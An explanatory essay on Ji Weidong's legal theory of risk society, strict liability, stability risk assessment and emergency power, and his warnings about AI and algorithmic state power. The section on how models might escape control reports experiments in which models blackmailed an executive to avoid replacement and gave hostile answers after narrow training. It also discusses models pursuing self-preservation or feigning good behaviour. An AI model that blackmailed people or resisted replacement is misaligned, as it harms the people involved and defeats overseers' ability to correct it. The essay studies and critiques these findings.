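# Ji Weidong on risk society, AI risk and the transformation of legal paradigms

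## What is a risk society, and why does Ji Weidong say it changes legal scholarship?

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a Chinese sociologist of law who studies how legal institutions work in a society as well as what their rules say. He grew up in China and studied in Japan and the United States, according to the publisher's notice for his 2022 book. He was dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2008 to 2018, then became University Professor of Humanities and Social Sciences there. He also heads the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies. Much of his work concerns constitutional law, courts and the legal profession. Since about 2010 he has also argued that modern industry and technology undermine the assumptions on which lawyers work, and in the 2020s he extended this argument to artificial intelligence. The argument starts from the risk society, an idea from German sociology.

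Ulrich Beck introduced the term "risk society" in *Risikogesellschaft*, published in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. It means a modern society whose main dangers come from its own technology, industry and decisions. Industrial society had always had accidents and pollution, but people thought they could calculate these risks. Statisticians could estimate how often boilers burst, insurers could price the losses, and better engineering would eventually reduce the harm. The Japanese legal philosopher Nakayama, in *风险概念・风险社会・东亚统治形态* (on the concept of risk, risk society and East Asian forms of rule), contrasts Beck with Max Weber, who thought modern life grows more predictable as knowledge grows. Beck thought this relationship had reversed. Nuclear power, food contamination, the hole in the ozone layer and a warming climate are results of successful science and industry, and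 nobody can calculate how much harm they may do.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens called dangers of this sort "manufactured risk". He distinguished them from external, natural risks such as storms and failed harvests. Manufactured risks come from modernisation itself, especially from new science and technology, so they have little history. An insurer can use a century of shipping records to price a voyage, but has no such record for a technology in its first decade.

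Beck also saw risk as political. In *风险社会与中国* ("Risk society and China"), a long published conversation (Beck, Deng and Shen, 2010), he explained that every risk presupposes a decision, and therefore somebody who decides. The people who decide also define the risk and collect the gains. Others, whom he called "living side effects", suffer the harm without taking part in the decision, and often without the information they would need to protect themselves. He wanted sociologists to ask who determines that a product is harmful, who has a right to which knowledge, what counts as proof and who sets the compensation. Lawyers routinely answer such questions when they deal with causation, burden of proof and damages, which probably explains some of his appeal to them.

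Beck agreed with his hosts that China faces industrialisation and its side effects at the same time. "Compressed modernization", a term he took from another scholar, speeds up the production of risks and leaves institutions no time to learn to anticipate them. But he added that nobody can apply his concepts outside Europe without reworking them, and Nakayama gives a similar warning about China.

### Ji's diagnosis

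In October 2010 the journal *Twenty-First Century* published essays on the state of various fields for its twentieth anniversary. The essay on law was Ji (2010), *風險性與法治* ("Risk and the rule of law"), which was three pages long. Japanese legal philosophers had already devoted their 2009 conference to the subject, and Nakayama (2010) set out the issues in *リスク社会と法* ("Risk society and law"). Ji's notes cite Beck, Giddens and a Japanese volume on the paradoxes of controlling risk.

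Ji, citing Giddens in a footnote, defines risk as the probability that unwanted facts, arising under man-made conditions, lead to unwanted results. This definition would cover the collapse of a badly built school in an earthquake, but not the earthquake itself. He infers that a society's risks are hard to prevent but that people can assign responsibility for them afterwards, which is why he thinks they concern the law so closely.

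From this angle, he continues, the legal system shows a split between those who make decisions and those whom the decisions affect. This split is close to Beck's, and it also resembles a distinction that Nakayama takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called a possible harm a "risk" if it follows from one's own decision and a "danger" if it does not. In these terms, a dam is a risk to the ministry that builds it and a danger to the village below. The ministry and the village can agree on every fact about the dam and still disagree about whether to build it.

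Ji's largest claim is that lawyers can no longer understand social life and its order by assuming that things are absolute, certain, uniform and measurable. Governments and individuals have to make judgments as conditions change from moment to moment. Ji doesn't illustrate the four terms, but tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, offers an example. Liu (2014), in *风险社会大规模损害责任法的范式重构* (on rebuilding liability law for mass harm), says that tort law can function only if harm is certain, limited, measurable, foreseeable, controllable and private. A broken leg meets all six conditions, but the slow poisoning of a river basin by many factories may meet none, because the victims are numerous, the illness may appear decades later and no single discharge explains it. Liu concludes that society should rely mainly on regulators acting before harm occurs. Liu's list makes Ji's claim much more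 concrete, though only for one branch of law.

Ji argues that legal scholars should give up legal dogmatism, which treats law as a closed body of rules from which a trained reader deduces the answer. He also rejects the utilitarianism that he traces from Jeremy Bentham to Richard Posner, the American judge who evaluated legal rules by economic efficiency. He objects that it judges everything by a single measure, whether efficiency, wealth or GDP. He briefly dismisses two other positions as one-sided and absolute: Robert Nozick's libertarianism, which gives individual rights near-total priority over the state, and Michael Sandel's communitarianism, which holds that law cannot be separated from a community's moral convictions.

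Ji argues this point briefly, and a utilitarian has an obvious reply. Economists developed expected utility theory to deal with uncertain outcomes, and they can count pollution or a financial crash as a loss like any other. Ji's objection works only if people cannot measure the dangers on one scale, either because nobody knows the probabilities or because the people affected value the losses too differently. He does not argue for either in the essay.

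Ji proposes replacing these theories with a programme that begins with facts. He wants legislators and judges to draw on information processing and on other disciplines, including the natural sciences, and to examine the side effects of growth as systematically as its achievements. He wants law to protect a plurality of values and ways of life, keep people and their environment in harmony, and adjust competing claims rather than issue commands, as it used to. Norms should prevent harm and serve long-term planning, though he does not explain how a legislature can plan far ahead when conditions change from moment to moment. He bases several proposals on these ideas, covering procedure and liability and including a larger role for liability without fault.

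Ji closes by remarking that traditional Chinese law always treated the exception as the everyday case and took emergency as the starting point for its institutions. He thinks it therefore had some affinity with thinking in terms of risk, and was hard to reconcile with the framework of a "simple modernity", Beck's phrase for the industrial age's confidence in itself. Ji makes this claim in a single sentence and cites no legal code or case to support it. If he is right, the certainties that law is now losing were never fully accepted in China, and Chinese lawyers would be giving up an ideal they had only recently imported.

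He kept returning to the subject. The bibliography of *Towards the Rule of Law in China* (Ji, 2022) lists his 2009 chapter "Risk Management by the Law" and a 2018 volume he edited with Yang Li on legal responses to risks in governing very large cities. The 2022 book is a general work on Chinese law and politics. None of its six chapter titles contains the word "risk", although the third includes the phrase "paradigmatic innovation" and the publisher lists risk and uncertainty among the book's topics, along with AI, big data and COVID-19.

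In 2010 Ji proposed that debates on distributive justice should turn from dividing wealth to dividing possible dangers. Chou and Hsu (2016), in *進擊的世界風險社會挑戰*, an essay in Beck's memory, identify this contrast between two logics of distribution as a central part of Beck's theory. Ji (2020), in *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* (on new institutional paradigms for the century), made the same proposal, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. By then he had added the theme of communication, which he called the key word of the information age.

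### A probability that nobody can measure

Ji defines risk as a probability, but a few lines later tells lawyers to stop assuming that risk can be measured. This advice is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a probability is a measure.

Nakayama's account helps show where Ji's definition of risk goes wrong, or at least what it leaves open. In insurance and engineering, risk means the probability of an unwanted event, estimated from past statistics, multiplied by the size of the damage. Sociologists, psychologists and many decision theorists use the word more loosely for a future event that people do not want and believe may happen. Ji takes "probability" from the first definition and the unwanted facts and results from the second. In a footnote, he himself reports that decision theorists define risk as an *expectation* of unwanted results, which need not rest on statistics. The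 economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where someone can calculate the distribution of outcomes, as with dice or traffic accidents, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can. Most of what Beck feared is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

A rule that Posner favoured shows what this does to a court. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of harm times the loss:

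$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a safety system costs 1 million dollars and would prevent an accident costing 10 billion. If the probability of the accident is one in a million, the expected loss is 10,000 dollars and the owner can leave the system out without being negligent. If it is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 10 million dollars and leaving the system out is negligent. When competent experts' estimates span that range, the formula can justify either verdict. Beck had a related worry about the bell curve, which he thought had shaped the study of uncertainty in business, finance and social science. He told Deng and Shen that people who rely on it learn to ignore improbable extremes, and that the pretence of control then itself becomes a cause of disaster.

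Ji could repair the definition in at least two ways. He could treat probability as a degree of belief, which the footnote half suggests. Or he could say that only some dangers have become impossible to measure, and that actuaries can still calculate others, such as road accidents. Neither repair fits well with the rest of the essay, because Ji goes on to ask that law treat the probability of harm as a ground for responsibility and that officials compare risks and choose the lesser evil. The most charitable reading is probably the weaker claim that a judge can find one course of action more dangerous than another without attaching a number to either. The judge can revise that ranking when new facts come in, but it depends heavily on who makes it.

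### The quarrel over Beck in Chinese criminal law

Chinese criminal lawyers were debating the meaning of "risk" in the same years. Their dispute is not about Ji, but it shows the problems a loose definition can cause. It began with Lao Dongyan's 2007 article on public policy and criminal law in the risk society. Chen (2009), in *风险社会之刑法应对* (on criminal law's response to the risk society), then proposed a "risk criminal law" alongside the traditional one, while admitting that the new branch would challenge basic principles and carry large risks of its own. Supporters wanted the state to punish earlier, at the stage of preparation, possession or mere endangerment, and some wanted punishment without proof of fault. When a 2011 amendment made dangerous driving a crime, the legislature seemed to support the theory.

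Nan (2012), in *风险刑法理论的批判与反思* (a critique of risk criminal law), replied that these lawyers had borrowed Beck's word without his concept. Their lists of risks included traffic and mining accidents, air crashes, corruption, unpaid wages and the gap between rich and poor. Beck meant nuclear, chemical and genetic technology, ecological damage, financial crises and transnational terrorism. According to Nan, these dangers cross every border, cannot be perceived and often cannot be proved, arise from many steps that are each lawful, and bring benefits that nobody wants to give up. A car crash, by contrast, happens to particular people at one place and time, and ordinary law can deal with it.

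Nan also traces how the error spread. Lao had written a sentence covering everything from computer viruses and nuclear radiation to traffic accidents and rising crime, and later writers printed it in quotation marks as the view of Beck and Giddens.

Nan criticizes scientists and officials for using probability to declare a danger negligible. In Nan's account, each new reactor passes its safety assessment because the remaining chance of disaster is tiny, so more reactors are built and the tiny chances add up. Harsher punishment after an accident does nothing to reduce this growing risk, and may even calm the public enough for building to continue. Nan therefore wants science and politics to re-examine themselves before criminal law expands.

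The argument that Beck's readers misunderstood him is persuasive, but it does not prove that their reforms were wrong. Nan concedes that empirical research might show that traditional criminal law can no longer deal with ordinary accidents, and asks only that those who believe this do the research. In *风险刑法的理论错位* (on the theory's misplaced foundations), Hu likewise accuses both camps of misunderstanding risk, but he rejects Nan's view that the risk society is a real form of society. The two kinds of danger are also harder to separate in private law, where Liu counts large accidents among the typical mass harms of a risk society.

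Ji's account of risk matches Beck's only in part. His examples in 2010 were the greenhouse effect, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the SARS panic and the subprime crisis, all close to Beck's own. But his definition also covers car crashes, which are unwanted events under man-made conditions and have a well-documented probability. Courts and insurers can handle those without a new legal paradigm. For reactors and the climate, the problem is Ji's premise that people can assign responsibility afterwards. In a passage that Nan quotes, Beck denied that existing rules of causation, fault and liability can deal with such dangers, or that anyone can insure against them. Ji partly concedes this later in his essay, where he writes that responsibility is becoming harder to locate and fault harder to prove.

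## Who should decide, and who should answer for harm, when the outcome is uncertain?

When nobody can predict how a decision will turn out, and victims struggle to prove fault if it causes harm, lawyers need another way to tell a defensible decision from a reckless one. In his 2010 essay, Ji proposes three kinds of standard. Procedural standards cover how officials reach a decision, substantive standards cover what they answer for and how much freedom they have, and evaluative standards are for comparing the measures they might take. He describes all three in about a page, with almost no examples.

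### Hearings, discretion and the lesser harm

Ji wants decision procedures to include investigation and deliberation, which he sums up as a public hearing before a decision and another after it. Suppose a city wants to build a waste incinerator. Officials collect evidence on emissions and wind, residents and engineers challenge it, and the city picks a site. A year after the plant opens, they meet again to review measured emissions, and the city corrects what it got wrong. The second, less familiar hearing follows from Ji's view that officials in a risk society have to learn by trial and error. For the same reason, he wants to protect minority and dissenting opinions and keep rejected alternatives open, so that the city can reconsider another site if the chosen one fails. He also expects officials to inspect conditions on the spot and adapt to them. Because this gives them considerable discretion,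 he pairs it with divided powers and with channels for later review that legislators create in advance.

The people at such a hearing may not agree on what is dangerous. Qi (2009), in *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴* (on perceptions of risk and administrative law), reports a survey in which the American psychologist Paul Slovic compared how experts and lay people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Lay people ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 24th, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Qi wants regulators to publish better information and to communicate in a way that helps the public think rationally about risk.

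One of Qi's own examples makes it less clear that the public, rather than the experts, needed educating. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, hospitals were among the main places where the disease spread, and roughly one in ten known patients died. In a survey at the time, 78.7% of respondents agreed that hospitals were the easiest place to catch it. Qi contrasts this with the view of medical experts that infection in hospital was unlikely and that SARS was far less deadly than influenza. The example is a decent argument for hearings, but for a different reason from the one Qi gives.

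To limit discretion, Ji relies on tools such as sentencing guidelines and, more often, on a legal profession with shared standards that interprets statutes conceptually and logically. This is a little surprising, since he tells legal scholars to give up dogmatism. Perhaps he rejects dogmatism as a theory of law but keeps its techniques to restrain officials who would otherwise improvise. He concedes that how much justice this achieves will depend on the lawyers' character and learning.

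Ji judges a measure by whether it will solve the problem properly and in time, compared with other workable plans, and whether it is the lesser harm once officials have compared the risks of each course of action. That comparison should include inaction, since a landfill may leak but doing nothing leaves the city's rubbish uncollected. Ji leaves open who judges which harm is the lesser. If the incinerator gives a few villagers asthma and saves a million households a small fee, comparing the risks can't settle the matter without a judgment about how much each group's losses count. The hearing is the only place he provides for that judgment.

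### Why officials would rather not act

An official who licenses a medicine that later injures patients can be linked to a signed decision and identifiable victims, whereas one who never decides on the application cannot, even if more patients die without the medicine. Ji thinks that as decisions grow riskier, government departments become more inclined to avoid making them. He adds that contracting responsibility down to particular officials or units, a common practice in China, strengthens their motive to avoid blame or pass it on. He later extended this worry about evasion to opaque algorithms.

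Ji argues that detailed rules should specify the consequences of omissions as well as acts, and that matters officials now decide by virtue of their office should become rights that the parties can exercise themselves. Suppose residents suspect a factory of poisoning their wells but can only petition the environmental bureau, which can leave the petition unanswered. With a right to the monitoring data and a right to sue, they could proceed without the bureau.

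The second part probably matters more, for a reason Ji gives in a 2020 essay, though in a different context. A person who sues to protect a private interest also helps supervise the law from below. The Legalist tradition of Chinese statecraft instead set layers of supervisors over officials, which raised costs and left the supervisors with too much discretion. Adding another layer of inspectors to punish omissions would create the same problems.

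Rights of this kind help only if somebody has a reason to use them. When a harm costs each of a hundred thousand people a small sum, none of them gains by going to court. Liu describes two remedies. One is multiplied damages, which in China can be tenfold in food safety cases and threefold in consumer cases. The other is fees that lawyers collect only if they win.

### From fault to insurance

Ji wants administrators to rely less on prior approval and more on monitoring results, with courts as a check. He would allow responsibility to be based on the probability of harm, and he says the techniques to develop are strict liability (a duty to compensate without proof of fault) and insurance.

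Ji was asking for wider use of strict liability, which Chinese courts already knew and for which the legal reasoning was already available. Ye Jinqiang (2009), in *风险领域理论与侵权法二元归责体系* (on spheres of risk in tort law), divides the traditional fault principle into two claims, that whoever is at fault is liable and that whoever is not at fault is not liable. Lawmakers kept the first and gradually abandoned the second. For harm without fault, Ye asks in whose sphere the risk arose, considering who profits from it, who created and maintains it, who relied on whom, who can spread the loss and who could have protected themselves. Liu Shiguo (2002), in an article on fault and no-fault liability and the future Chinese civil code, reports that existing legislation applied strict liability to medical accidents, pollution and road accidents, and in principle to defective products.

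An illustration with invented numbers shows what the change does. Each use of a product carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, and customers use it 50,000 times a year:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 5 \text{ expected injuries}$$

Suppose a product is expected to cause five injuries a year, each costing 200,000 yuan, for a total loss of 1 million yuan. A guard costing 600,000 yuan a year would prevent all five. The maker is negligent under Learned Hand's formula if it leaves the guard off, because the guard costs less than the injuries it would prevent. But under fault liability the victims have to prove negligence. If only two of the five can, the maker pays 400,000 yuan, which is less than the guard costs, so it leaves the guard off and the other three victims bear 600,000 yuan themselves. Under strict liability the maker owes the full 1 million yuan, so fitting the guard is cheaper.

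If the guard instead costs 1.5 million yuan, neither rule gives the maker a reason to fit it, so five people a year still get hurt and the choice of rule only changes who pays. Under fault liability, the injured people bear the whole loss, because the maker was not negligent. Under strict liability, the maker pays and can recover the money by charging 20 yuan more per use.

Insurance covers the years with unusually many injuries. The average is five, but if the injuries are independent, there is about a 3% chance of ten or more in a year. An insurer that covers many such makers could charge this one 1.2 million yuan, or 24 yuan per use, and absorb the variation. It would need to charge makers less if they fit a worthwhile guard, because otherwise the policy would remove the incentive that strict liability gives them to fit one.

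All of this depends on knowing that the chance of injury is 1 in 10,000. If it could be anywhere from that to 1 in 100, the expected number of injuries ranges from 5 to 500, and the cost from 1 million to 100 million yuan. An insurer cannot set a sensible premium across that range, and a maker with 10 million yuan in assets would have nothing left after 50 injuries. Ye (2016), in *Risk Society and the Transformation of Damage Relieving Mechanism*, also wants insurance and social security to support tort law, but describes modern risks as calculable. Ji cannot rely on that premise, because he says that lawyers can no longer assume risks are measurable. His pairing of strict liability with insurance suits road accidents and most consumer products, but works much less well for new technologies, which are the cases that make his argument interesting.

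Compensation also gives victims no say in whether anyone should have run the risk. When Ji shifts the focus of distributive justice from wealth to dangers, he adds that decision power should be suitably dispersed. The village beside the incinerator would then have a share in the decision that exposes it to fumes. He does not say whether that share would be a veto, a vote or a seat at the hearing, which would give the village very different degrees of control.

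### Liu's case for licensing first

Liu also starts from the risk society, but would rely mainly on prior licensing and safety standards, whereas Ji would loosen prior approval. Compensation moves a loss from one person to another but leaves society just as much poorer, while prevention avoids the loss. Liu takes four considerations from the economist Steven Shavell: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, how likely it is to be made to pay, and what regulation and liability each cost to run. A firm that knows its own process, can pay for the harm and is easy to sue will be careful under the threat of liability, but a thinly capitalised chemical company may gamble that a disaster won't happen and declare bankruptcy if it does.

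Liu keeps tort liability for mass accidents, such as the contaminated Sanlu milk powder of 2008, because victims can usually identify a culprit and a cause. He adds compulsory insurance and relief funds. For harm that accumulates from many lawful activities, such as urban smog, he proposes compensation funds financed mostly by the industry, with the rest from the state, insurance payments and donations. Japan did something similar after the Fukushima accident, when it required even power companies with no part in the accident to contribute. Claimants on Liu's funds would have to show exceptional harm but not whose wrong had caused it.

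Liu's position seems stronger when harm is irreversible, because monitoring results comes too late for the people already harmed, and Ji himself wants norms to prevent harm. Ji's approach looks better for products that change quickly and fail in small, visible ways, because a licensing office will often know less than the firm and can delay useful products for years.

Liu, however, also has a measurement problem, because he uses Learned Hand's formula to decide which precautions are worth taking a few pages after arguing that the harms of a risk society cannot be measured. Without a probability of harm, a regulator is no better placed than a judge, except that it can make the applicant produce the evidence. Liu quotes the 1998 Wingspread statement on precaution, which puts the burden of proof on the proponents of a hazardous activity rather than on the public. Ji could adopt that rule without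 giving up his later monitoring.

### What happened when China assessed "stability risk"

China has tried something resembling Ji's first hearing on a large scale, the social stability risk assessment. Lin (2019), in *社会稳定风险评估的法治批判与转型* (a rule-of-law critique of these assessments), traces the practice to the city of Suining in Sichuan. In 2005, after an incident over the restructuring of a cotton mill, Suining barred major projects from starting until officials had assessed the risk of unrest. The central authorities promoted the idea nationally. In 2012 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, required such assessments for major investment projects and listed hearings among the ways to collect opinions.

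The Commission's three risk grades measure the danger that residents pose to a project. A project is high-risk if most people object, react especially strongly and may stage large protests. It is medium-risk if some people object strongly and conflict may follow, and low-risk if most people support it and officials can win over the rest. A factory that releases poisons could therefore count as low-risk if nobody had heard about it, and a harmless one could count as high-risk because of rumours. Ji wanted hearings to bring out the danger that a project poses to residents, which these grades do not measure.

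Lin objects that this replaces the question of right and wrong with a calculation of advantage. Officials may drop a lawful land acquisition for a public purpose because residents threaten a disturbance, and once residents understand this, they have a reason to threaten one. In many places a bad assessment worked as a veto, and superiors punished officials for any unrest regardless of fault. Lin warns that local governments may even bring in an assessment themselves, then cite the high risk as grounds for not performing an awkward legal duty. He shares Ji's worry about inaction, but he names no case that would confirm it. The warning is still a problem for Ji's remedy, because a consultation procedure would give local governments an excuse not to act.

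Lin would still reform the assessments rather than scrap them. Assessors found that they could not predict opposition without asking people, so they began consulting them as a way to forecast it, and the consultations then began to change projects. In one case, which Lin takes from a planning engineer, assessors of a waste incinerator worked in stages and negotiated at each one. Over 70% of the people they consulted gave conditional support, and the project's backers met the five conditions and answered 41 suggestions. In Maoming, by contrast, protests against a chemical plant broke out in 2014, when the project was still being planned and no stability assessment had begun. Lin wants assessment to start when a project is first proposed and to continue after the decision. The result would be advisory, and officials would explain publicly why they followed or overrode it. This is close to Ji's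 pair of hearings, and Lin reached it by examining what had gone wrong. However, Lin is too generous in counting official publicity for a project as part of risk communication, because persuading residents to accept a plant is different from finding out whether they should.

In 2019 the State Council's regulation on major administrative decisions required local governments to hear all sides and let the public take part through several channels. Stability assessment has also continued, and in 2024 the city of Nantong drafted a local standard for it.

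### When there is no time for a hearing

Zhang (2022), in *风险社会对参与决策的拷问* (on participatory decision-making in a risk society), argues that participatory and deliberative procedures are too slow to respond adequately. Planned, step-by-step decisions suited industrial society, but in a risk society officials face sudden events under great time pressure. He instead proposes "responsive-sensing" decisions (感应性决策), in which the decision-maker acts on a direct sense of the crisis and its circumstances.

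This is convincing for a flood or the first week of an epidemic. It is much less convincing for an incinerator, which takes years to plan, or for the slow poisoning of a river, which is closer to what Beck had in mind. Direct sensing can also be mistaken, as the SARS experts were, and without some procedure nobody is obliged to notice.

Ji had already conceded in 2010 that emergencies call for decisiveness and that people acting in haste find it hard to attend to norms, but he argued that this does not justify a zone without law. His solution is to apply the procedure before and after the emergency. Before a flood, for example, a city settles who may order an evacuation and on what evidence. During the flood, the mayor gives the order without a hearing. Afterwards, a court or assembly examines what the mayor did and corrects it where it can.

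Two scholars at Ji's law school disagree about how far law can limit emergency decisions. Bin (2021), in *系统论观察下的紧急权* (a systems-theory account of emergency power), divides an emergency into a part that officials can handle by routine and a part that requires a decision outside routine. Bin argues that neither proportionality nor due process can bind the decision-maker absolutely in the second part, where experience, political responsibility and public trust are more important limits. Gan (2024), in *How the Rule of Law is Still Possible*, holds that no emergency decision with real authority occurs in a legal vacuum. Such decisions are limited by earlier decisions of the same kind that proved effective, and by the need to win final approval afterwards from the people and their representatives.

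Ji can accept much of what Bin says, since reviewers can examine a decision that no rule dictated. They would still need a standard to judge it by, and if proportionality was too demanding when the decision was made, someone has to explain why it is fair to apply it afterwards. Review also cannot restore a house that the city demolished to save a dyke.

It also matters what counts as an emergency and when it ends. The State Council's 2019 regulation exempts emergency-response decisions from its procedures and leaves them to separate emergency legislation, so an official who can call something an emergency escapes the ordinary duty to consult. Ji remarks that traditional Chinese law treated the exception as the everyday case, and the exemption makes that tradition look less attractive. Such a tradition might well produce officials who act fast, but Ji's scheme depends on the emergency ending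 and a review beginning, which may never happen where the exception is normal. Ji described such a case in 2020. In many provinces and cities, the health codes that Chinese authorities introduced to control Covid-19 had already outgrown their purpose and time limit and were becoming a permanent digital identity system linked to online government services. An expiry date that only a fresh public decision could extend would have forced the authorities to decide publicly whether to keep the codes, but Ji's 2010 rules call for later review without setting a deadline.

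## What dangers does Ji see in AI?

Ji sets out his fears about AI most fully in *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, where he also returns to the health codes. The article appeared in 2025 but mostly describes AI as it stood in 2023. It examines what digital technology does to the sovereign state. Ji compares the state to the Leviathan of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought people could escape a war of all against all only by handing their power to one sovereign. Ji thinks that online platforms, blockchains and large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it) all take some of that power away from the state, and he calls them monsters. But the state can also use digital technology to become stronger than before.

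Ji fears both that people will lose control of AI and that whoever keeps control of it will dominate everyone else. Reducing the first danger increases the second, because citizens have reason to fear a state strong enough to control hundreds of language models.

### Four risks of language models

Chinese developers had launched 79 language models by May 2023 and 238 by the end of October, according to the figures Ji cites. He lists four risks that such models pose.

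One danger Ji sees is that chatbots collect more personal information than search engines do. If an operator knows a lot about its users and its interests conflict with theirs, it can steer them into choices they would otherwise reject. For example, someone might tell a chatbot about their debts while its operator earns commission on loans.

Another danger is "hallucination", when a model confidently states something false. Ji traces this to generalisation, because a model learns from limited data but has to handle unlimited new questions. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI later added a cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess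 would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" would score better. This matters to lawyers because part of the problem then results from a choice by developers, who could have scored their models differently.

Ji's third risk concerns intellectual property, both in the works that models learn from and in what they produce. He wants digital watermarks to make AI-generated content more credible and to clarify who is responsible for it. A watermark can help show that a machine wrote a false medical leaflet, but it doesn't settle whether the developer, the clinic or the person who typed the request should be liable for the harm.

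The last risk is that models obtain confidential information, manipulate public opinion or create security holes in the state's central computer systems. This was probably the most speculative of the risks in 2023, and it is now among the best supported. In a note to a 2026 essay on accelerationism, Ji cites Claude Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic announced that April. He writes that its ability to find software vulnerabilities threatened banks and hospitals, and that American agencies began to intervene.

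Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* (on Chinese AI legislation), objects to such lists in general. Sun thinks they treat AI as uniform and its risks as arriving all at once, which lets anxiety drive regulation. The objection fits Ji's list fairly well, because he doesn't say how likely any of the four dangers is or distinguish a chatbot that answers questions from a model with access to a bank's systems.

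### How models might escape control

Ji's argument about loss of control begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. Ji infers that programmers cannot write down all the rules of language, or even set clear goals for a machine to learn it. Engineers instead use neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce their errors. They found that much larger networks perform dramatically better. These networks find for themselves the features they use, whereas engineers once designed them, for example by programming a spam filter to count words such as "prize".

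Up to this point Ji gives reasons, and the account is broadly right, although developers do set a precise training goal, usually to predict the next piece of text. The problem is that this goal differs from what they actually want. Ji then asserts that models which "mould" themselves will set their own sub-goals, are likely to slip out of human control, and will develop values very different from ours. None of this follows from the loss of hand-designed features, since a network can find its own way to recognise cats without having any goals concerning cats.

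He could have made a stronger argument. Even without strange values, a system that pursues almost any task over time has a reason to keep running and gather resources, since it cannot finish the task if someone switches it off. Training also selects for behaviour, and a model might behave well because it is honest or because honesty earned approval during training. Developers who look only at its behaviour can't tell which.

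Experiments from 2025 support both points. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read and send email. Some models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The experiment does show models adopting a harmful sub-goal that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, in about a fifth of its replies to a selected set of unrelated questions.

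Ji's conclusion therefore looks better in 2026 than his argument for it. But the second experiment counts against his claim that human design has become meaningless, because the researchers changed the model's apparent values by changing its training data. Cheng and Gong go further than Ji in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, writing that growing capability is producing a new kind of intelligent entity in "species-level antagonism" with humans. Capability alone would not make such an entity an opponent, so their argument, like Ji's, needs a premise about what the entity wants.

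### Pausing, and whose values to align with

Ji reports that experts and industry leaders have proposed suspending the development of large models, aligning them with human values and regulating them more strictly. He neither endorses nor rejects a pause. On value alignment, he cites a warning in an essay from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that uneven AI development will create mistrust between countries and that agreeing internationally on AI's values may be one of the century's hardest problems.

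That is a problem of whose values a model should follow. Ji's own argument about loss of control raises a second problem, which he hardly discusses, of how to make a model reliably follow anyone's values. Even if every government agreed on a list of values, developers would still have to make the model follow it and check that it does.

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been much more direct. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. He told the reporter 沈 (2023) that large models can turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks, and that six months would help but not be enough. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes his warning to the UN Security Council that nobody has given a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind. SiliconANGLE's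 *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also asked laboratories to pace their development voluntarily and governments to coordinate.

Ji's 2026 essay divides opinion between those who want strict regulation of AI research and accelerationists, who want faster innovation. It focuses on the second group because others have written so much about the first, and it does not discuss whether to pause AI development. Ji traces accelerationism from the British philosopher Nick Land to the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants technology entrepreneurs to run the state like a company, and then to people around President Trump. He worries more here about a few men owning the machines than about the machines escaping human control.

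### The Algorithmic Leviathan

Ji has long worried about an "Algorithmic Leviathan", by which he means dominating power that someone exercises through algorithms. The state is his main case, but he also describes private ones, such as blockchain game players who run bots on many computers to monopolise a game's resources. An alliance of the state and the platforms would be stronger than either alone. Ji gives a small example of such an alliance from 2015, when China's Supreme People's Court agreed with Sesame Credit, a scoring system linked to Alibaba, to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to help enforce judgments.

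The power comes from a difference in what officials and the public can see. Decisions made by an algorithm that learns from data are hard to understand or explain, so an official can blame the system for a bad decision and the person it harmed cannot hold anyone accountable. Meanwhile, sensors, cameras and phones let the official see that person's movements and purchases. Ji compares this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. People who might be watched at any moment tend to behave, so the authorities rarely need force.

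During the Covid-19 epidemic, a red health code on a phone could keep its owner out of shops, trains and offices. Ji writes that red codes and pop-up warnings "electronically shackle" certain groups of people. But he also sees some movement in the opposite direction in Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, when residents organised themselves, with one person arranging bulk food purchases and another the testing of a building. He follows the surveillance scholar David Lyon in noting that people often cooperate in being watched, for instance by wearing devices that track their health, and that fear of disease made them more tolerant of surveillance.

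The best-known abuse of the health codes supports Ji's fear but not quite his explanation. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province found that their codes had turned red when they tried to travel to protest. The discipline authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and they punished five of those officials. Officials, not an opaque algorithm, had decided to use a public health system for another purpose, and explaining the code's algorithm to the public would not have stopped them.

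The state's response to the other digital monsters may also strengthen the Algorithmic Leviathan. In April 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology began linking the country's supercomputing centres into one network to supply language models with computing power. Ji accepts that a shared foundation avoids wasteful duplication, and adds that it clearly helps to maintain digital sovereignty and concentrates the Leviathan's power. His two fears conflict in practice here, and he doesn't say how much concentration would be too much.

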